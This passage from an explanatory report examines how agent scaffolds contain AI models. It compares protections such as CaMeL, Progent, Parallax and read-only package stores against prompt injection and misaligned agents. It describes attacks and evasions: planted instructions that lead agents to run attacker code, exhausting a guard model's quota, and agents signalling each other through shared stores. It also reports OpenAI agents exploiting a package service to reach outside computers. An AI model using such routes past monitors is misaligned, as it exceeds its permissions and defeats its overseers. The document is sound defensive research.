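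In the invented example, the strict scaffold helped the worse model more. In OpenClaw, the approval layer helped Claude more than DeepSeek. Both patterns are possible because the benefit depends on whether the scaffold stops the actions that a model tends to take. Gertler and colleagues cite a study of ordinary performance with a similar result. Changing the scaffold sometimes affected scores more than changing the model did, and could reverse the ranking of the models.

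AI control gives a reason to count the scaffold's contribution first, because the aim is to know how much the scaffold prevents without relying on the model's restraint. In the example, that is 38 points. But this figure assumes that model A resembles the model the operator fears. If model A is merely careless, the 2% rate under the strict scaffold may be far too low an estimate for a model that studies the scaffold and looks for the runs in which it fails.

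### Why the multipliers can't be compared

It is tempting to rank the published results by the size of their effect:

| Test | What changed | What the researchers counted | Before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, auto-approve off | Scaffold | Harmful effects that occurred | 95.6% to 29.2% | 3-fold |
| Zhu and colleagues, network isolation | Scaffold | Harmful effects that occurred | 57.1% to 0.8% | 69-fold |
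| OpenAI, production scaffold | Software and system prompt | Compromise of computers outside the task | Rates not given | Over 100-fold |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials | 39% to 3.1% | 13-fold |
| Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek to Claude | Model | Attacks that got through | 83.0% to 17.0% | 5-fold |

The table doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models, even though two of the three largest reductions came from stricter scaffolds. The size of each reduction depends on its starting point, and the researchers chose different ones. OpenAI started from a light research set-up, and a company that started from a well-protected product would have had less to gain. Similarly, comparing Claude with a more cautious model than DeepSeek would have produced a smaller gap.

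The tests also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues can count several harmful effects in one run, while Anthropic counts scenarios. Some of the agents acted on planted text, whereas OpenAI's were trying to solve a hard task. A network block might stop nearly all attempts to send data out but not stop an agent from deleting local files.

Ratios become unstable when few failures remain. The 69-fold reduction compares 137 harmful effects with two, out of 240 checks in each setting. It would have been 46-fold if three had remained and 137-fold if only one had. The ratio is undefined when a protection stops every harmful effect. Codex CLI's limit on file locations reduced 40 harmful effects to zero, but even if those 40 checks were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce that result. Checks from repeated runs of the same few tasks are not independent,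 so the uncertainty is larger.

Effects can rank differently in percentage points than in ratios. Auto-approve has the smallest ratio in the table but one of the largest differences, at 66 points. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude in OpenClaw is also about 66 points, but this is a coincidence. It doesn't show that models and scaffolds matter equally, because the two studies used different tasks, attacks and measures.

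The reductions also can't be multiplied together. In the invented example, the strict scaffold alone makes harm 20 times rarer, and the better model alone makes it 10 times rarer. If the effects were independent, the two together would make harm 200 times rarer, which is a rate of 0.2%. The example's rate is 1%, because the hardest cases get past both. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction and Anthropic's thirteenfold one therefore don't imply that a company with both improvements would be 1,300 times safer.

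A fair comparison would run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks and report harm rates and task success for each combination. Shan and colleagues come closest, with six models in two settings, but both settings use the same weak platform. Zhu and colleagues test a wider range of scaffolds and plan to add more models. Even a full comparison would not include a model that was trying to cause harm, so it would also need scripted runs like those in *Ring-0 by Default*, which test the scaffold alone.

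## Which designs make a scaffold easier to trust, and where do they stop?

A scripted test treats every request to the scaffold as potentially hostile, whatever the model intended. Several researchers have designed scaffolds around the same assumption. They rely mostly on six ideas that are older than AI agents:

| Design | Failure it addresses | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks outside the model | The model ignores, misreads or forgets a rule | A separate program approves each action before it runs |
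| A small trusted base | A flaw goes unnoticed in a large, general-purpose component | Use a purpose-built program with few functions |
| Credentials out of reach | The agent finds a password or key and uses it elsewhere | A gateway adds the key to approved requests, so the agent never holds it |
| Independent layers of isolation | One flaw gives the agent access to everything | Combine a sandbox with separate network limits and narrow accounts |
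| Refusal when a check breaks down | A check crashes or times out, and the action goes ahead | Treat a missing or garbled answer as a refusal |
| Tracking where data came from | Steps that are each permitted add up to a leak | Label data by source and sensitivity, and check the labels before anything leaves |

A check that runs outside the model can still be vulnerable if it shares a process with the agent. A process is a running program with its own memory, and code in one part of it can often interfere with another part. *AgentKernel* points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces policies on agents, runs in the same process as the agents it governs. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that puts the model and the check in separate processes. The model's process can propose actions but can't open files, run tools or connect to the network directly. The second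 process checks each proposal before carrying it out.

Credentials often reach an agent by accident. Simon Hegelich and colleagues note in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that programs started by an agent can inherit the user's cloud keys because the scaffold never removed them. Their design removes every inherited setting that is not on an approved list before a program starts.

A scaffold has to block actions after unusual failures as well as crashes. Parallax sometimes asks a guard model whether an action is safe, and the action may itself contain text written to sway the guard's answer. The guard has to repeat a secret string in its reply, and the system blocks the action if the string is missing. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the principle to logging by blocking any action the scaffold can't produce evidence of.

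Layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. The same attack may work on two models that read the same text, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that got past both a model and its guard. A guard model and a network block make a better pair, because text that gets past the guard has no effect on the block.

### One package, two services

Suppose the agent repairing the date code needs a software package that handles leap years. The operator could let it use a broad service that many agents share, like the one in OpenAI's tests. The service has its own internet access and accounts, and it downloads whatever an agent requests.

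Computer scientists call such a service a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. It has authority from both the operator and whoever sends a request, and it can't separate the two. An agent with no internet access can therefore use the service's connection.

Alternatively, the operator could give agents a read-only package store. A separate program, which agents cannot contact, downloads packages that somebody has approved into it. The store has no internet connection and no credentials for other systems.

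| What the agent tries | Broad shared service | Narrow read-only store |
|---|---|---|
| Install the approved date package | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Install a package that nobody has approved | Succeeds, even if the package is malicious | Fails until somebody approves it |
| Contact an outside server | May succeed, because the service can make the request | Fails, because the store is offline |
| Leave a message for another agent | Succeeds if agents can create a file or folder | Fails, because agents cannot write to the store |
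| Take over the service through an unknown flaw | Gains internet access and any stored credentials | Gains control of the packages that other agents install |

The last row shows why the narrow store still needs a second layer. If each installer compares a package with a fingerprint kept elsewhere, an agent that takes over the store can't silently replace the package. The store also has to be read-only in practice. If it downloaded missing packages on demand, one agent's request would change what other agents could find, and agents could use that to signal each other.

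Neither service can determine whether an approved package is safe. If an attacker had taken over the date package before its approval, as happened with axios, the store would deliver the malicious version to every agent that requested it, and the sandbox would have to contain it.

The narrow store works because installing an approved package is a small, well-defined job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that containment is especially hard to build and validate if it depends on large, general-purpose services.

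### CaMeL and what followed

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is an influential early design for stopping prompt injection with defenses outside the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot change that program.

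Suppose a user asks the agent to send Anna the report she requested in her last email. The planning model writes a program to find the email, extract the report's name and send her the report. Because the planning model never sees the email, a sentence planted there can't add a step that sends files to a stranger. It could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong name, so CaMeL also tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. The software that runs the program checks those tags before each tool call.

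CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Debenedetti was also the lead author of AgentDojo. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the kinds of attack that CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. Its developers also showed two ways that information could still leak indirectly, for example through whether an error occurred.

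Later work found it hard to extend the design:

- When several agents work together, one agent's message can reach the next agent's planning model as if it were a trusted request. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, two agents treat a planted instruction as untrusted data, but the third agent's planner reads it directly and leaks private information.
- *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that run shell commands and tested it, along with another control on agents' privileges, on five models. Neither control produced a measurable drop in successful attacks. The result applies only to these adaptations, which left out much of the original system. A likely reason is that one shell command can do many different things, so a rule that permits the task's commands may permit the attack too.

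CaMeL is also a partial solution for AI control. It keeps outsiders from rewriting the plan, but a misaligned planning model could write a harmful plan itself. Only the checks on each tool call could then block it.

Progent, another 2025 system, leaves the agent unchanged and checks the name and inputs of every tool call against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the headline results for such systems come mostly from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Earlier defences that tried to make models recognise malicious text also looked strong on fixed attacks. When researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of those defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

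Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with this kind of adaptive attack. Progent lets a model widen the rules during a task, so they disguised the harmful action as a routine, approved step to persuade that model. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An ordinary attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and 25.8% without it.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The test used one handwritten attack and a small model, and the disguise may have made the agent itself less likely to act. In one of the three kinds of work, the model ignored every planted instruction even without a defence. The researchers are from LaunchSafe, a company which is building tools on this type of defence. With Progent, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

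### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Progent checks each tool call separately, so it misses cases where an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email, but not one after the other. Muruaga's system keeps a record of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. If an agent passes work to a second agent, the second can't have any permission the first lacks.

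Hegelich and colleagues call their guiding principle the separation of intelligence and authority. A model may propose any action, but it can't grant itself permission. Their system, ActiveSecHarness, tracks how far to trust the source of data separately from whether the data is secret. A public bug report, for example, is untrusted but not secret. Once the scaffold has summarised the report, the agent may edit project files and run tests offline, but it may not connect to the network. A password is secret even if it comes from a trusted file, so after reading it the agent can no longer use the network or run unrestricted commands.

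The summary is a weak point because it could include an instruction planted in the report. The agent would then follow that instruction and could edit files to do so, though it still couldn't send anything out.

The labels also stay attached to data as it passes between agents. In one of the test cases, an agent reads a secret and writes a disguised copy into a shared notes file, and a second agent tries to send the notes to an approved website. Each step is permitted on its own, but the system refuses to send the notes because the file has inherited the label "secret".

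*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on recovery. The system filters incoming text, checks each proposed action, limits the agent's tools and regularly saves copies of the agent's state. These layers share information. If a check finds signs of an attack, the system restores an earlier state and reduces what the agent may do until a period passes without trouble.

Lin and colleagues designed SafeHarness for outside attackers, so in its final check, a model classifies doubtful actions as coming from either the user's legitimate intent or a prompt injection. An action that a misaligned model chose for its own reasons fits neither category.

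### What the tests measured

| System | Who designed the test | Attacks | Main result | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeHarness | Its developers, using existing benchmarks | Five types of attack | Attack success down by about 42%, unsafe behaviour by about 38% | Lin and colleagues report no loss of core usefulness |
| Parallax, default mode | Its developer | 280 fixed cases | Blocked 277 (98.9%) | Refused none of 50 legitimate actions |
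| Parallax, strictest mode | Its developer | The same 280 | Blocked all 280 | Refused 18 of 50 (36%) |
| ActiveSecHarness | Its developers | 132 fixed cases | Blocked 124 (93.9%), then all 132 after its developers added rules | Refused none of 120 legitimate actions |
| Muruaga's system | Its developer, mostly using existing benchmarks | Harmful calls inserted into ordinary tasks | Data theft on AgentDojo fell from 75–100% to 0% | Task success fell by 8.6 or 13.9 points, depending on the setting |

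None of these figures comes from an attacker who kept adapting to the defence. Parallax's 280 cases include 26 aimed at its own checking system, but their content was fixed too. In three of the four projects, the developers also sent harmful requests straight to the scaffold, as in the scripted runs of *Ring-0 by Default*, so the results don't depend on the model's restraint.

Fokou did so because, in early runs, two Claude models and a Llama model refused every harmful request, which left Parallax untested. The runs with injected requests also revealed that Parallax lacked rules for credential files and system folders. Fokou added those rules and 17 patterns for recognising attacks, then reported the scores on the same suite. The 98.9% therefore shows how well Parallax handles attacks Fokou had already studied, and it would probably do worse on new ones.

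The same problem explains the two figures for ActiveSecHarness. It first blocked 93.9% of attacks and missed eight, three of which would have had no effect because of how the system runs commands. After the developers wrote five rules for the others, it blocked every attack. The 93.9% figure is the better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Hegelich and colleagues also ran 12 attacks that unfolded over several steps, and 12 ordinary jobs of similar length:

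| Method | Attacks stopped | Ordinary jobs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step on its own | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Block most actions after the agent reads any outside text or secret | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Track trust and secrecy separately | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

This is the clearest evidence here for tracking where data came from, but the sample was only 12 attacks. A method that stopped only three-quarters of such attacks could still have stopped all 12 by luck.

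Rules about combinations are less effective against harm that takes a single step. Muruaga dealt with destruction and manipulation by comparing each action with a task description the user declares at the start. With this check, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation. The system can't detect unwise actions that fit the declared task.

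Parallax checks the command that starts a program but does not read the program itself, which is a serious limitation for coding agents. An agent could write harmful code and run it, and this would appear to the scaffold as only an ordinary file edit and an ordinary command. Writing and running code is most of what a coding agent does, so this design still needs a strong sandbox around whatever it approves.

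Its guard model is also limited by default to 100 calls a day, which prevents an attacker from running up costs. Fokou argues that the system stays safe when the calls run out, because fixed rules and simpler classifiers remain. But those caught only 206 of the 280 attacks in what appears to be the strictest mode. Unless the system then refuses everything it would normally send to the guard, an agent could use up the day's calls to make its later attacks less likely to be detected.

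### What a proof about code leaves unproved

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within some range, whereas tests can only sample the program's behaviour. It used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company, and Claude found bugs in the process that people had missed for years.

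Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, verified program checks every step and rejects anything invalid. Only this proof checker has to be in the trusted base. An operator could therefore use even a possibly misaligned model to write proofs, as long as someone other than the model decides what it has to prove.

The 123-library project had a narrow scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. The proofs show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check when the input is under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

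Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof of this kind to cover a whole x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic, they verify the compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result.

A scaffold built from crash-free parts could still have most of the flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026. Ruflo, for example, accepted commands from strangers without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. It notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Because the rules are unwritten, someone has to write them down before anyone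 can prove that a program follows them.

Writing a program in a formal language can be useful in itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into one. This led to 16 sets of fixes, some for errors that depend on the timing of events. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call the bugs real but caution that finding them doesn't show the code is correct. A proof covers only the model of the program and the specification it uses. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their warning also applies to its product.

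A proof that the narrow package store never accepts a write from an agent would be useful, and the store is small enough to make one realistic. An operator with this proof would still not know whether agents can reach the internet some other way, whether an approved package is malicious, or whether the real processor behaves like the mathematical model used in the proof. Cursor's sandbox had a similar gap, because the helper programs that acted on the agent's files ran outside it and a proof about the sandbox alone would not have covered them.

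### From instructions to rules

People usually state what they want in ordinary language, but a program can enforce only exact rules. For example, "leave the tests alone" might become a ban on changing anything in the tests folder. The agent could still change which tests run by editing a settings file outside that folder. Banning changes to settings would prevent that, but it might also block the repair the agent was asked to make.

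*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct translation. The instruction and the rule should agree on whether to allow an action in every situation the deployment can reach. No program can check this directly, because the instruction is ambiguous. The paper divides the difficulty into three unsolved problems:

- Somebody has to define words such as "sensitive" for the particular deployment.
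- The comparison between instruction and rule has to be reliable, which might require people to write policies in a more restricted style.
- The method that produces the rules needs a limit on how far they can depart from the instruction, even as the task changes.

Even a perfect rule has to be enforced by software that has the relevant information. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may change, and the browser controls which websites receive a cookie. Each has the information it needs for that decision. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level commands, with no such layers in between. In an example from *AgentKernel*, an attacker plants a false memory, and the agent uses it when writing a file. The operating system treats this as a normal write because the program has permission.

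A guard could judge an action better if it knew the action's purpose, but the agent could use the context that explains the purpose to mislead the guard. Parallax therefore withholds the conversation and the task from its guard model. In its default mode, all three attacks that got through were ambiguous actions that the guard misjudged, including the deletion of a temporary file. ActiveSecHarness decides from facts such as the exact file location and network address. Persuasive wording can't change those facts, but they don't show why the agent wants the file.

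Tracking data by label depends on someone assigning the right label at the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems treat everything the user types as trusted, although the user may have pasted in text from a stranger. They also report that one system, FIDES, treats data as trusted when someone forgot to label it, instead of refusing it.

Labels become less informative as a model mixes its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes, as one remedy, removing a piece of input and checking whether the agent's action changes. If it doesn't, the action probably did not depend on that input and need not inherit its label. The paper treats this as a direction for research, and the method would require extra model runs for every input tested.

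Some tasks require untrusted data to influence decisions. If a user asks an agent to read each new email and add any meeting requests to a calendar, a stranger's text has to cause an action. Existing systems ask the user to approve such actions, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

Strict rules also prevent some useful work, as the tests of Progent and the network blocks in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* showed. Parallax's strictest mode refused a third of ordinary requests, and few developers would keep using a scaffold that did that.

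### Would a capable enough model get out anyway?

Some critics argue that these designs only delay a breach, because a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it, as OpenAI's agents already have. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident resulted from poor containment. The shared package service broke three of the paper's five principles, and the paper concludes that containment has to follow the principles everywhere, including in such services.

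Explicit rules have three other advantages, according to the paper. People can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it. They can analyse the rules and the code that enforces them instead of relying only on known attacks. They can also tighten a policy by removing permissions, which never allows anything that was previously forbidden.

This is a good answer to the claim that the incident proves containment hopeless, but it is less convincing about much stronger models. The third advantage holds only if the enforcing code is correct, which the critics doubt. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and a stronger model would presumably find more. Hegelich and colleagues go further than the paper and say that enforcement at the boundary does not depend on the model's ability. That is true of a rule the code enforces perfectly, but their own first test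 found five gaps, and a more capable model is more likely to find such gaps.

The critics' argument also has a limit, because greater ability doesn't help an agent use a function that isn't there. A read-only offline store offers far less to exploit than Artifactory did. Defenders can also use the same models to find bugs and write proofs. Containment therefore seems most likely to last where the agent's job is narrow, and least likely where the agent needs internet access, many tools and the freedom to run any code, as it does in many of the most valuable uses.

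The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, draws a stricter conclusion and advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for security problems. Instructions planted in the software led an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer, and the safeguards did not prevent it. The institute also rejects human approval as a remedy, because people under time pressure trust the agent too readily or stop reading the approval requests.

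The institute's central premise is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from much the same premise but concludes that operators should build better controls around the model. The demonstration doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because it tested existing products rather than the designs described here. But none of these designs has faced a determined attacker who adapts to it, and even a low failure rate could be unacceptable in a power grid. It is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence before deployment in such settings.

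Better containment would also address only part of the institute's concern. If an operator let the agent inspect the software in an offline sandbox with no credentials, planted instructions could do little direct damage, but they could still lead the agent to report that malicious software is safe. Controls on actions do not prevent this, because the only output is text, and the harm comes later when somebody believes the report and installs the software.
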